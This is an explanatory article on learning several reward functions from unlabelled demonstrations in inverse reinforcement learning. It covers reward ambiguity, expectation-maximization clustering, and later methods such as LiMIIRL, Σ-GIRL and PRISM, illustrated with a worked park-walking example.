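# Learning several reward functions from unlabelled demonstrations by clustering

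## Reward functions, demonstrations and missing labels

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses recordings of behaviour to infer the reward function that the demonstrator appears to pursue. A reward function is a rule that scores each thing an agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this rule and searches for behaviour with a high total score. IRL suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can score, such as driving. Researchers have also used it just to find out what people want. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) mentions earlier work on taxi drivers' route preferences and on the timing of liver transplants.

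Most IRL algorithms assume that a single reward function underlies all the data (single-task IRL), but recordings of people often violate that assumption. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate et al., 2011) gives the example of a driver who wants to reach the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. The recordings include the driver's steering but have no label for the goal behind it. Clustering methods sort the recordings into groups and infer one reward function for each group.

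### States, actions and rewards

A walker crosses the same park every morning. The path forks five times, each time into a long, dry branch and a short branch full of puddles, and the two rejoin before the next fork. The walker wants dry shoes on some mornings and is late on others.

The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has states (the fork where the walker stands) and actions (take the dry branch or the wet one). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. In the park the next state is certain, but in Choi and Kim's driving simulator a car sometimes fails to change lanes when the driver tries. A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. A policy gives the probability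 of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted total reward it earns on average, and an optimal policy has the highest value. A demonstration, or trajectory, is one recorded sequence of states and actions, here one morning's walk.

To keep the unknown part small, most of this work assumes a linear reward function:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

The features $\phi$ are known measurements of a state and action, and the algorithm has to find the weights $\theta$. The park example needs two features, one that equals 1 on a dry branch and one that equals 1 on a short branch. Suppose the careful walker puts a weight of 1.4 on dryness and 0 on shortness, and the hurried walker puts 0 on dryness and 1.4 on shortness. Each of these two reward functions is an *intention*. The researcher picks the features in advance, so if none of them measures puddles, the algorithm cannot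 learn that a walker minds puddles, however much data it has. Most work on several intentions has also used discrete states. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes this limitation in connection with a study that sorted students into types using 17 discrete features.

### From rewards to choices and back

People do not always take the best action, even by their own lights. An IRL algorithm therefore needs a model of how choices depend on rewards, and the usual one is the Boltzmann policy, a noisy chooser:

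$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the chooser picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. In the park both branches lead to the same next fork, so everything after the choice cancels out and only the immediate rewards matter. With $\beta = 1$ the careful walker takes the dry branch with probability $e^{1.4}/(e^{1.4}+1)$, about 0.8, and the hurried walker takes it with probability 0.2.

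The likelihood of a trajectory $\xi$ is the product of the probabilities of its choices:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The transition probabilities are the same under every reward function, so comparisons can ignore them. Suppose one morning's walk has four dry branches and then a wet one. Its likelihood is $0.8^4 \times 0.2$, about 0.082, under the careful intention and about 0.0013 under the hurried one, a factor of 64. Maximum-likelihood IRL, the method that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues propose, searches for a reward function by starting from random weights and repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that increases the log-likelihood of the data.

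To score the result, Choi and Kim use the expected value difference (EVD):

$$\text{EVD} = \left| V^{*}(r_A) - V^{\pi^{*}(r_L)}(r_A) \right|$$

Expected value difference (EVD) is the highest expected reward anyone could obtain under the true reward function $r_A$, minus the expected reward, also under $r_A$, from following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward function $r_L$. Lower is better. A careful walker who acts on the hurried reward function loses 1.4 at each fork, or 7 over the five forks without discounting. Computing EVD requires the true reward function, so it is suited to simulations in which the experimenter specified that function.

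EVD measures the value lost by acting on a wrong reward function, not how wrong the function is. If the algorithm gave the careful walker a dryness weight of 0.1 when the true weight is 1.4, the dry branch would still be the best choice at every fork, so EVD would be zero. Yet the learned reward function would predict that the walker takes the dry branch only 52% of the time.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

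Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. This problem, called reward ambiguity, is as old as the field, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treated it as a key issue. The simplest example is a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's.

Different reward functions can also share an optimal policy in less trivial ways. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, which assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In effect, the walker receives a bonus for arriving at the third fork and loses it on leaving. These gains and losses cancel along any route, except for a term that depends on the starting point, which the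 walker cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also showed that any transformation beyond these two can change which policies are optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

A noisy demonstrator is more informative than a perfect one, because how often the walker makes mistakes shows how much the walker cares. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, given the environment and a known $\beta$, a Boltzmann policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and one further change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. This ambiguity remains even with infinite data. It does not include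 rescaling, because rescaling changes the policy in ways an observer could see. In the park, doubling the careful walker's weights would raise the share of dry branches from 80% to 94%. If $\beta$ is unknown, rescaling is ambiguous too, because doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged.

The zero reward function is also much less attractive here. It makes every walk optimal but gives each branch at a fork a probability of one half, so the walk with four dry branches has likelihood 0.031 under it, against 0.082 under the careful intention. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues rely on this effect. They gave their algorithm a single path through a 5×5 grid, a shortest route to a goal that also happened to miss the puddles. A demonstrator indifferent to puddles could have taken the same path, but the maximum-likelihood fit still gave puddles a lower reward than dry ground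 because that made the observed path more probable. This inference is reasonable, but one path is weak evidence that the demonstrator disliked puddles.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure the remaining ambiguity for a close relative of the Boltzmann policy, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. For any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so $n$ remain free. Linear features reduce the ambiguity but don't eliminate it. In the park, weights of 1.4 and 0 produce the same walks as weights of 2.4 and 1.

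Cao and colleagues also showed that if two agents share a reward function but discount the future differently, or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their two policies together usually determine that function up to an added constant. Using this result requires knowing that the two agents share a reward function, and unlabelled data doesn't include that information.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. Skalse and colleagues point out that it does no harm when all the candidate reward functions lead to the same outcome, as they do when the aim is an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data. They also prove that the candidates can lead to different outcomes when the transition probabilities change. For someone who wants to know what a person values, rather than copy what the person does, a second problem is that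 a wrong model of choice can yield a wrong reward function however much data there is. Real people are not Boltzmann choosers. For instance, they discount the future in a different pattern from the one above, and they are often sensitive to risk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats this problem at length.

### The problem without labels

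In the unlabelled problem described by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, the learner has $N$ trajectories $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$ from a known environment whose reward function is missing. At most $K$ intentions produced these trajectories, where $K < N$, and each intention has its own weights $\theta_k$. Each trajectory came from exactly one intention, and every intention produced at least one trajectory. If each trajectory had a label $y_i$ naming its intention, the problem would split into separate IRL problems, one per intention. Without labels, the learner has to recover them along with the weights.

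Labelling each walk by comparing likelihoods, as in the calculation above, requires the reward functions, but fitting the reward functions requires the labels. The expectation-maximization algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues handles this by alternating between estimating the labels and fitting the reward functions.

Two assumptions in this statement can be relaxed. Choi and Kim do not require $K$ to be known, but they still assume that each trajectory has a single intention. That assumption fails if a walker checks the time at the third fork and starts to hurry. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) relaxes it by assigning an intention to each step, though it still assumes Boltzmann choices and a finite set of $K$ reward functions.

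### Two shortcuts that fail

If we ignore the missing labels and fit one reward function to all the recorded walks, it may not describe any of the walkers. Suppose half of the walks are careful and half hurried, so that walkers take the dry branch half the time overall. The best single fit is then a walker with no preference between the branches. With three careful walks for every hurried one, the dry share is 65%, and the fit is a walker with a mild preference for dry shoes (a weight difference of about 0.6, compared with 1.4 for the careful walker). The best choice under that fit is to take the dry branch every time, which is ideal for the careful walker but the worst possible result for the hurried one.

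Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a 9×9 grid whose cells held dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. Their reward function A favours silver and is neutral about gold, B favours gold and is neutral about silver, and A+B favours both. They pooled demonstrations for all three and ran a single-task algorithm on the pool. The result did well under A+B but never earned a positive reward under A or B, even in the best of five runs. The pool held 1,000 trajectories for each of the other two reward functions and at most 100 for the one under test, so this imbalance may explain some of the failure. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also found that pooling did worse than clustering, in a highway simulator where one person imitated four styles of driving.

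The opposite shortcut is to fit each trajectory separately and compare the results afterwards. This avoids averaging across different preferences, but each fit has almost no data. A careful walker takes the dry branch at all five forks on about one morning in three. From such a walk alone, the maximum-likelihood weight on dryness has no upper limit, because a larger weight always makes five dry branches more probable. On about one morning in seventeen, the same walker takes two dry branches or fewer, and the fitted weight is negative, as if the walker preferred puddles. Choi and Kim reject separate fitting because one trajectory may hold too little data for a reliable reward function, and grouping unreliable reward functions afterwards may not yield anything meaningful. In Gleave and Habryka's grid, single-task IRL needed 50 or more trajectories of the right kind to find a good policy even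 in its best run, and several runs still ended with negative rewards with 100 trajectories.

Separate fitting can beat clustering when the clustering is done poorly. Choi and Kim tried separate fitting in their driving simulator, with three trajectories of 40 steps from each of three simulated drivers, and reached an average EVD of 0.52. The clustering algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did worse, with 0.89 when it could use up to six clusters and 4.53 when it could use only three. Choi and Kim's separate fits were Bayesian, with a prior distribution over reward functions that keeps the weights from growing without bound. They attributed the clustering algorithm's results to its getting stuck in poor solutions.

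### Labelled tasks and unequal skill

*Labelled multi-task IRL*, the problem Gleave and Habryka address, resembles learning from unlabelled demonstrations but needs different tools. There are several reward functions, but each demonstration is labelled with its task, so the demonstrations don't need sorting. The difficulty is that some tasks have very few demonstrations. The remedy is to borrow information from the other tasks, for example through a shared prior, which is a distribution over reward functions that the algorithm learns from all the tasks. Gleave and Habryka observe that the clustering methods of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues and of Choi and Kim don't borrow information in this way. Once these methods have grouped the trajectories, they treat each group as a separate single-task problem.

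The other related problem is learning from demonstrators who share one goal but differ in skill. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on multiple experts addressed this problem. In the Boltzmann model, the demonstrators all have the same $\theta$, but each has their own $\beta$. It then makes sense to combine their demonstrations, giving more weight to the reliable people, but combining demonstrations with conflicting intentions produces a reward function that describes none of the demonstrators.

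Behaviour alone does not always show which of the two situations applies. A careful walker with $\beta = 0.5$ takes the dry branch 67% of the time, and so does a more reliable walker with $\beta = 1$ who cares half as much about dry shoes. The choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the weights, so no number of walks through this park can distinguish these two walkers. A hurried walker is easier to distinguish, because noise alone would not make someone who wants dry shoes take the wet branch most of the time.

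## Fitting a mixture of reward functions by expectation-maximization

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues treat unlabelled demonstrations as the output of a mixture model, in which several hidden sources each produce a share of the data. Each morning, chance picks one of $K$ intentions, the $k$-th with probability $\rho_k$, and a walker with reward weights $\theta_k$ then makes every choice on that walk. The shares $\rho_k$ add up to 1. An observer sees the choices but not the intention, so the probability of a trajectory is a sum over the intentions that could have produced it. The likelihood of all $N$ trajectories is

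$$L(\rho,\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k \, P(\xi_i \mid \theta_k)$$

Here $P(\xi_i \mid \theta_k)$ is the product of Boltzmann choice probabilities from the previous section. The aim is to find the shares and weights that maximize $L$.

The inner sum makes this hard. Taking logarithms turns the product over trajectories into a sum, but the logarithm of a sum does not break up any further, so the best weights for one cluster depend on the weights of all the others. If each trajectory had a label $y_i$, only one term of the inner sum would remain, and the log-likelihood would be

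$$\sum_{i} \log \rho_{y_i} + \sum_{i} \log P(\xi_i \mid \theta_{y_i})$$

The left-hand sum depends only on how often each intention occurs, and the right-hand sum splits into one ordinary IRL problem per intention.

Expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing data, puts probabilities in the place of the missing labels. It starts from random shares and weights and alternates between two steps. The E step computes the *responsibility* of each cluster for each trajectory, which is the probability, given the current estimates, that the trajectory came from that cluster:

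$$z_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \, P(\xi_i \mid \theta_k)}{\sum_{j} \rho_j \, P(\xi_i \mid \theta_j)}$$

The M step averages the labelled log-likelihood over these probabilities, which gives

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k} z_{ik} \log \rho_k + \sum_{i}\sum_{k} z_{ik} \log P(\xi_i \mid \theta_k)$$

and then maximizes it. The shares and the weights appear in different terms, so the algorithm can update them separately:

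$$\rho_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{ik}, \qquad \theta_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_i z_{ik} \log P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

A cluster's new share is its average responsibility across the trajectories. Its new reward weights come from maximum-likelihood IRL on the whole data set, with the log-likelihood of trajectory $i$ multiplied by $z_{ik}$. A trajectory with responsibility 0.5 therefore counts half as much as one that certainly belongs to the cluster.

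Repeating the two steps never lowers the likelihood. For any positive numbers $z_{ik}$ that add up to 1 over the clusters,

$$\log \sum_k \rho_k P(\xi_i \mid \theta_k) \;\ge\; \sum_k z_{ik} \log \frac{\rho_k P(\xi_i \mid \theta_k)}{z_{ik}}$$

because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when the $z_{ik}$ are the current responsibilities. The M step raises the right-hand side, summed over trajectories, and the left-hand side has to be at least as high. The argument only needs the M step to make some improvement, so it still holds if the IRL algorithm stops before reaching the best weights.

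The M step takes most of the computing time. To adjust the weights of one cluster, the algorithm computes the value of every action in every state, calculates how probable those values make the observed choices, changes the weights slightly to make the choices more probable, and repeats. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.5 and computed the values with 100 passes of value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each action from the values of the actions that can follow it.

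### One round in the park

A shorter walk has four forks, and the model has two clusters, intentions A and B. Under the current estimates, walkers with intention A take the dry path at each fork with probability 0.9, those with intention B take it with probability 0.5, and each intention accounts for half of the walkers. Three walkers take the dry path at 4, 3 and 2 of the forks, respectively.

| Dry choices | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Responsibility of A | Responsibility of B |
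|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.6561 | 0.0625 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.0729 | 0.0625 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0081 | 0.0625 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The walk with three dry choices has likelihood $0.9^3 \times 0.1$ under A and $0.5^4$ under B. The shares are equal, so A's responsibility for the walk is $0.0729/(0.0729+0.0625)$, or 0.54. EM uses the walk to refit both clusters and does not have to assign it to only one.

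In the M step, A receives $0.91+0.54+0.11$, about 1.57 walks' worth of data, so its share rises to 0.52. Those 1.57 walks contain about 6.3 choices, of which about 5.5 are dry, and A's refitted dry rate is 0.88. B's is 0.61. In most environments this refit would be a full IRL problem. In the park, the best-fitting reward function is simply the one that reproduces the weighted dry rate $p$, and inverting the Boltzmann formula gives the difference between the two rewards:

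$$\theta_{\text{dry}} - \theta_{\text{short}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, A's preference for dry shoes falls from 2.20 to 1.97 and B's rises from 0 to 0.45. The probability of the three walks under the mixture rises from 0.00086 to 0.00106.

### The experiments of 2011

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the algorithm in a 5×5 grid with a start, a goal and puddles in the middle. The data were five trajectories from a simulated expert that always walked around the puddles and seven from another that ignored them on its way to the goal. The reward function had three features (goal, puddle and everything else) and their negatives.

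The researchers set $K$ to 5, more than the two intentions in the data, to give the algorithm spare clusters. After ten rounds, the five clusters contained two distinct policies and three duplicates. EM assigned the clear-cut trajectories to the right expert and spread the ambiguous ones over several clusters. After the first round, for instance, it gave one trajectory from the expert who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of coming from the expert who avoided them. That seems reasonable, since someone who ignores puddles can still miss them by chance.

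EM doesn't remove the copies because, when two clusters have the same weights, dividing their combined share between them in any proportion leaves the likelihood $L$ unchanged. The researchers could recognize the copies because they knew the answer, and they matched clusters to experts by hand. A user who doesn't know the number of intentions has to choose $K$ some other way.

A highway simulator gave a harder test, with human driving and random transitions. The car travelled at constant speed along three lanes with an off-road strip on each side, and the driver could go left, go right or stay in lane. One person imitated four drivers:

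- Safe avoided collisions and stayed on the road.
- Student avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road.
- Demolition hit every car and stayed on the road.
- Nasty hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road.

The recordings lasted between ten seconds and two minutes. EM ran for ten rounds with $K = 6$, which meant solving 60 IRL problems.

The task was then to drive well by Student's standards after seeing a new Student trajectory. EM used its clusters to estimate the new trajectory's style, and it earned more reward than both the pooled fit and learning from the new trajectory alone. The second comparison is the better argument for collecting unlabelled data, because old recordings, most of them of drivers with other aims, helped with the new driver once EM had sorted them. The evidence is thin, though, because the test used only one of the four styles, and a single person acting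 out four caricatures probably produces tidier clusters than four real drivers would.

The researchers also tried seven learning algorithms in the M step. The two that maximize a likelihood, their own and maximum entropy IRL, did best. Maximum entropy IRL assigns each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward (with an adjustment for random transitions). It had done poorly in an earlier test with a single expert and trajectories of at most 60 steps, so its success here may be partly due to the longer recordings.

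### Local optima and starting values

Depending on where it starts, EM may converge to a local maximum of the likelihood instead of the global one. For example, if two clusters start with the same reward weights, they explain every trajectory equally well, so EM refits both to the same pooled data and they never separate. The algorithm starts from random values to avoid this.

Random starting values don't always help. If EM keeps running on the park example, the two dry rates keep approaching each other (0.86 and 0.64 after the next round, then 0.84 and 0.66) until both clusters settle at 0.75, the overall dry rate. They then describe the same walker, with a reward difference of 1.10 between the paths. In a second stable solution, about 6% of walks come from someone who always takes the dry path, whose preference for dryness therefore has no upper limit, and the rest come from someone who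 takes it 73% of the time. The probability of the data is 0.00117 under the merged solution and 0.00118 under the second, so likelihood barely distinguishes them, although they describe very different people. EM converges to either solution if it starts close enough to it.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found the same pattern at a larger scale. From random starts, EM often ended in solutions that had nearly the same likelihood as the best one but much worse reward functions. The usual remedy is to run EM from many random starts and keep the run with the highest likelihood. That works poorly when good and bad solutions have almost equal likelihoods.

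LiMIIRL chooses the starting point by clustering the trajectories before doing any IRL. It has three steps:

1. Add up the features along each trajectory, discounting later steps, to get one vector $\phi(\xi)$ per trajectory. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm such as $k$-means on these vectors.
2. Set each starting share $\rho_k$ to the fraction of trajectories in group $k$.
3. Set the starting weights $\theta_k$ either to the mean feature vector of the group or to the result of single-task IRL on the group.

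EM then runs as usual from this warm start. In the park, the feature vector contains the counts of dry and short branches. With equal numbers of careful and hurried walks over five forks, $k$-means would separate the walks with three or more dry branches from the rest. About one careful walk in seventeen would be grouped with the hurried ones, which is a good enough start for EM.

Using the mean feature vector as a set of reward weights is reasonable in maximum entropy IRL because the probability of a trajectory grows with $\theta \cdot \phi(\xi)$. This product is large for trajectories whose features point in the same direction as $\theta$. If the groups lie in different directions, each group's mean gives its own members a high probability and the members of other groups a low one.

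Snoswell and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that most trajectories of each intention are typical ones, which lie close together in feature space and at some distance from those of the other intentions. They also assume that the initial clustering is mostly right, with at most a fraction $\delta$ of each group being misplaced or atypical. They then bound how far the first round of EM can move the responsibilities. Averaged over trajectories, the total change is at most

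$$\epsilon = 2\delta + (1-\delta)\,\frac{2(K-1)}{b+K-1}$$

where $b$ grows exponentially with the distance between the groups. With three clusters, 5% of trajectories misplaced and $b = 100$, the bound is about 0.14, on a scale where 2 would mean that every trajectory had switched clusters completely.

Snoswell and colleagues call such a start "near-optimal", but the theorem bounds how much the responsibilities move, not the error of the reward functions. Small movement alone is little evidence that a solution is good, since the merged solution in the park doesn't move at all. The theorem does imply that if the initial clustering is mostly right and the groups are well separated, EM will not immediately undo that clustering.

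Experiments by Snoswell and colleagues are more direct evidence. They built a grid world called ElementWorld, in which an agent crosses lanes of different elements, such as water, dirt and grass, to reach the far side. Each intention has one preferred element, which gives a reward of −1 per step, while the other elements give −10. They ran each method on 100 random grids, with three intentions and 100 demonstrations, and supplied the correct $K$. They measured clustering error on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement with the true model and random clustering scores about 1. To compare sets of reward functions, they extended expected value difference (EVD) by pairing learned reward functions with true ones, splitting shares where necessary, in whichever way gives the lowest total EVD.

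| Starting point | EM rounds | Seconds | Negative log-likelihood on new data | Clustering error | Generalized EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-means, weights from IRL | 3.4 | 33 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| $k$-means, mean features | 5.1 | 22 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True labels supplied | – | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Lower is better in every column. The warm start with weights from IRL did about as well as a method that received the true labels. Random starts were only 2% worse than the warm start on likelihood, but their reward functions lost 82% more value. The 95% intervals for EVD overlap slightly (3.70 ± 1.11 for the warm start, 6.75 ± 2.09 for random starts), so the size of the warm start's gain in EVD is uncertain. Its gains in speed and clustering are clearer.

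Snoswell and colleagues added wind, which randomly replaces the agent's chosen move and makes the groups harder to tell apart. All the methods got worse, but starting from $k$-means generally kept its lead. It also stayed ahead when some intentions were much rarer than others. A softer initial clustering, which spreads each trajectory over several groups, did worse than $k$-means and was especially sensitive to unequal group sizes.

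Snoswell and colleagues also applied the method to GPS recordings of taxis in Porto, on a road network of 292,604 segments, with 24 features for road type, number of lanes and region. The number of intentions was unknown, and a preliminary clustering suggested about three. Starting from weights found by IRL cut the average running time from 198 to 68 minutes, while starting from mean features saved no time, which they attribute to poorly separated groups. The final likelihoods hardly differed, and the learned reward functions were largely similar whatever the starting point. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward functions, so it is unknown whether starting from IRL weights also made the learned ones better. In the fitted models, 85% to 90% of drivers preferred roads with higher speed limits.

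### Clustering without a model of the environment

The 2011 algorithm needs the transition probabilities, or at least a way to try out policies, because each adjustment of the weights requires new action values. It also needs a finite list of states and actions. Σ-GIRL, the algorithm in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020), removes both requirements and works from the recordings alone.

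It begins by fitting a policy $\pi_w$ to each person's recorded choices, with adjustable parameters $w$. This is plain imitation and involves no rewards. If the person's policy is the best one available for their reward function, then a small change to $w$ should not increase their expected total reward. In other words, the gradient of that reward with respect to $w$ should be zero. For a linear reward function the gradient is a matrix times the reward weights, so the condition is

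$$G\,\theta = 0$$

Each entry of $G$ measures how much the expected total of one feature would change if one policy parameter changed slightly. Standard formulas estimate $G$ from the recorded trajectories and the fitted policy, without simulation. IRL then means finding weights whose product with $G$ is zero. Ramponi and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which rules out the all-zero reward function and fixes the reward's scale.

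With limited data, the estimate $\hat G$ contains errors, so usually no weights satisfy the condition exactly. Σ-GIRL models the errors as Gaussian with covariance Σ and chooses the weights for which $\hat G\theta$ is closest to zero relative to its uncertainty. Entries estimated more precisely therefore count for more. If the correct weights are unique and Σ is known, the expected error in the weights shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories.

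This procedure also gives the likelihood of each person's data under any given weights, which is enough to run EM. The E step computes each cluster's responsibility for each person, and the M step refits each cluster's weights to everyone's data, counting each person in proportion to the cluster's responsibility for them.

Σ-GIRL clusters people instead of trajectories. It requires the data to show who produced each trajectory, and it assumes that each person has one intention throughout. Snoswell and colleagues point out that this makes the problem partly labelled, and that treating every trajectory as a separate person would not remove the need for labels, because estimating Σ takes more than one trajectory. The method would suit a park where each regular has fixed tastes, but it could not separate a single walker's late mornings from their other mornings.

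The zero-gradient condition also treats randomness differently from the Boltzmann model. Suppose the careful walker's fitted policy has one parameter, the probability of taking the dry branch, and its value is 0.8. A walker who prefers dry shoes could get more reward by raising it to 1, so the gradient is zero only if both branches have equal weights. Σ-GIRL would therefore infer that the walker is indifferent, whereas the Boltzmann model treats the remaining 20% as mistakes. The method thus needs a policy class in which the demonstrator has reached an optimum, such as one where the amount of noise is fixed and only the average action can vary.

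Ramponi and colleagues tested the clustering in a continuous version of the puddle grid. One agent ignored the puddles. Three others avoided them by different but equally good routes, one starting upwards, one downwards and one choosing at random. A method that groups agents by how they move might split these three, although they share a reward function. Σ-GIRL grouped the agents by intention more accurately than the 2011 algorithm did. It was also much faster, taking 1.25 seconds against 61 with five demonstrations per agent, and 1.5 against 93 with a hundred. The older algorithm was at some disadvantage because it had to work with discretized actions and kept its 2011 settings.

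The same experiment shows why grouping people with different habits can help. Σ-GIRL could not recover the right weights from the upward-going agent's trajectories alone, but it could when it combined them with the downward-going agent's. A second route with the same purpose eliminates some of the many explanations that fit the first.

Ramponi and colleagues studied what made 14 real Twitter accounts retweet. They collected 468,304 tweets from the accounts these users followed, between November 2018 and January 2019, and assumed that a user saw each tweet with probability 0.01. The reward features were the popularity of the retweeted post, the number of recent retweets and a measure of the time between retweets. With $K = 3$, popularity had 78% of the weight in one cluster, which contained a bot, a company and two human-resources managers. The six accounts in another cluster had little interest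 in popularity and seemed to avoid retweeting often. These groups are plausible, but there is no correct answer to check them against, and the weights may depend on the assumed probability of seeing a tweet.

### Later versions of the algorithm

Much of the later work still alternates between computing responsibilities and refitting, but changes one part of the procedure. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) saves computation by solving each IRL problem only partially in each round. The likelihood argument still holds as long as each partial solution is an improvement. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the linear reward function with a neural network and tries two versions of EM that sample cluster labels instead of using every responsibility in the calculation.

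Other methods compute responsibilities for single steps instead of whole trajectories, so the intention can change within a trajectory. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that the intention follows a Markov chain, so the chance of switching depends only on the current intention, which does not fit a walker who becomes more impatient with every puddle.

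The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM, replaces the chain with a small recurrent neural network, which summarizes the trajectory so far and outputs a probability $f_{tk}$ for each intention $k$ at step $t$. The responsibilities have the same form as before, with these probabilities in place of the fixed shares:

$$z_{tk} = \frac{f_{tk}\,\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_{tj}\,\pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

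The M step again splits exactly into training the network to predict the responsibilities and solving a separate weighted IRL problem for each intention. PRISM solves each IRL problem with a least-squares formula instead of gradient steps. The formula requires discrete states and a known or estimated transition model, so PRISM lacks the main advantage of Σ-GIRL.

A gridworld with a hidden frustration counter tests the switching. The simulated agent heads for a goal, and each barrier it meets makes it more likely to give up and return to the origin. PRISM located the switches well and had a lower EVD than the Markov-chain method for both intentions (2.40 against 2.51 for reaching the goal, and 5.60 against 6.12 for giving up). A single-task method had a lower EVD than both for reaching the goal (2.06) but a higher one for giving up (6.74), as one would expect if a single reward function mostly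 captures the more common intention.

PRISM's most interesting data come from ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze of 127 nodes for seven hours. Water was available at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, the method found one reward function that leads to the water, one that leads back to the entrance and a diffuse one that looks like exploration. An earlier method had found similar groups in the same data, but PRISM predicted held-out choices better, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. This comparison may overstate PRISM's advantage, because the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took. If the score uses the network's output directly, the intention probabilities already contain information about the choice they help to predict. The match between the reward functions and the mice's visits to the water and the entrance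 is more convincing evidence than the score.

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not alternate between clustering and reward learning. They argue that when the two depend on each other, a failure in one spreads to the other and is hard to diagnose. Their method trains a neural network to place similar trajectories near each other, clusters them, and only then runs IRL on each cluster. LiMIIRL begins in much the same way, but its EM rounds can still move a trajectory to another cluster whose reward function fits its choices better.

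In their experiments with simulated robots, plain $k$-means with the correct $K$ scored 1.00, a perfect match with the true groups, on two of the five tasks, but only 0.43 on a robot arm reaching for targets and 0.53 on a walking robot. The trained representation raised the latter two scores to 0.84 and 0.78. The main comparison was with a neural imitation method that needs some labelled examples, not with EM, so the results don't show how much EM's repeated refitting would have added.

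## When the number of intentions is unknown

EM needs the number of clusters $K$ in advance, but the number of intentions behind unlabelled recordings is rarely known. If $K$ is too low, at least one cluster must cover several intentions, and its reward function is a compromise between them, like the pooled fits in the park. If $K$ is too high, the algorithm may split one intention's trajectories between several clusters, which leaves less data for each fit. With as many clusters as trajectories, the algorithm can end up fitting each trajectory separately.

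Mone and colleagues measured both kinds of error on simulated robots. They used $k$-means and Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural imitation method that needs a fixed $K$ and a few labelled examples. The scores below measure how well the clusters match the true groups, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task and method | True groups | $K=3$ | $K=6$ | $K=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, $k$-means | 6 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
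| Pusher, Ess-InfoGAIL | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Hopper, $k$-means | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Hopper, Ess-InfoGAIL | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

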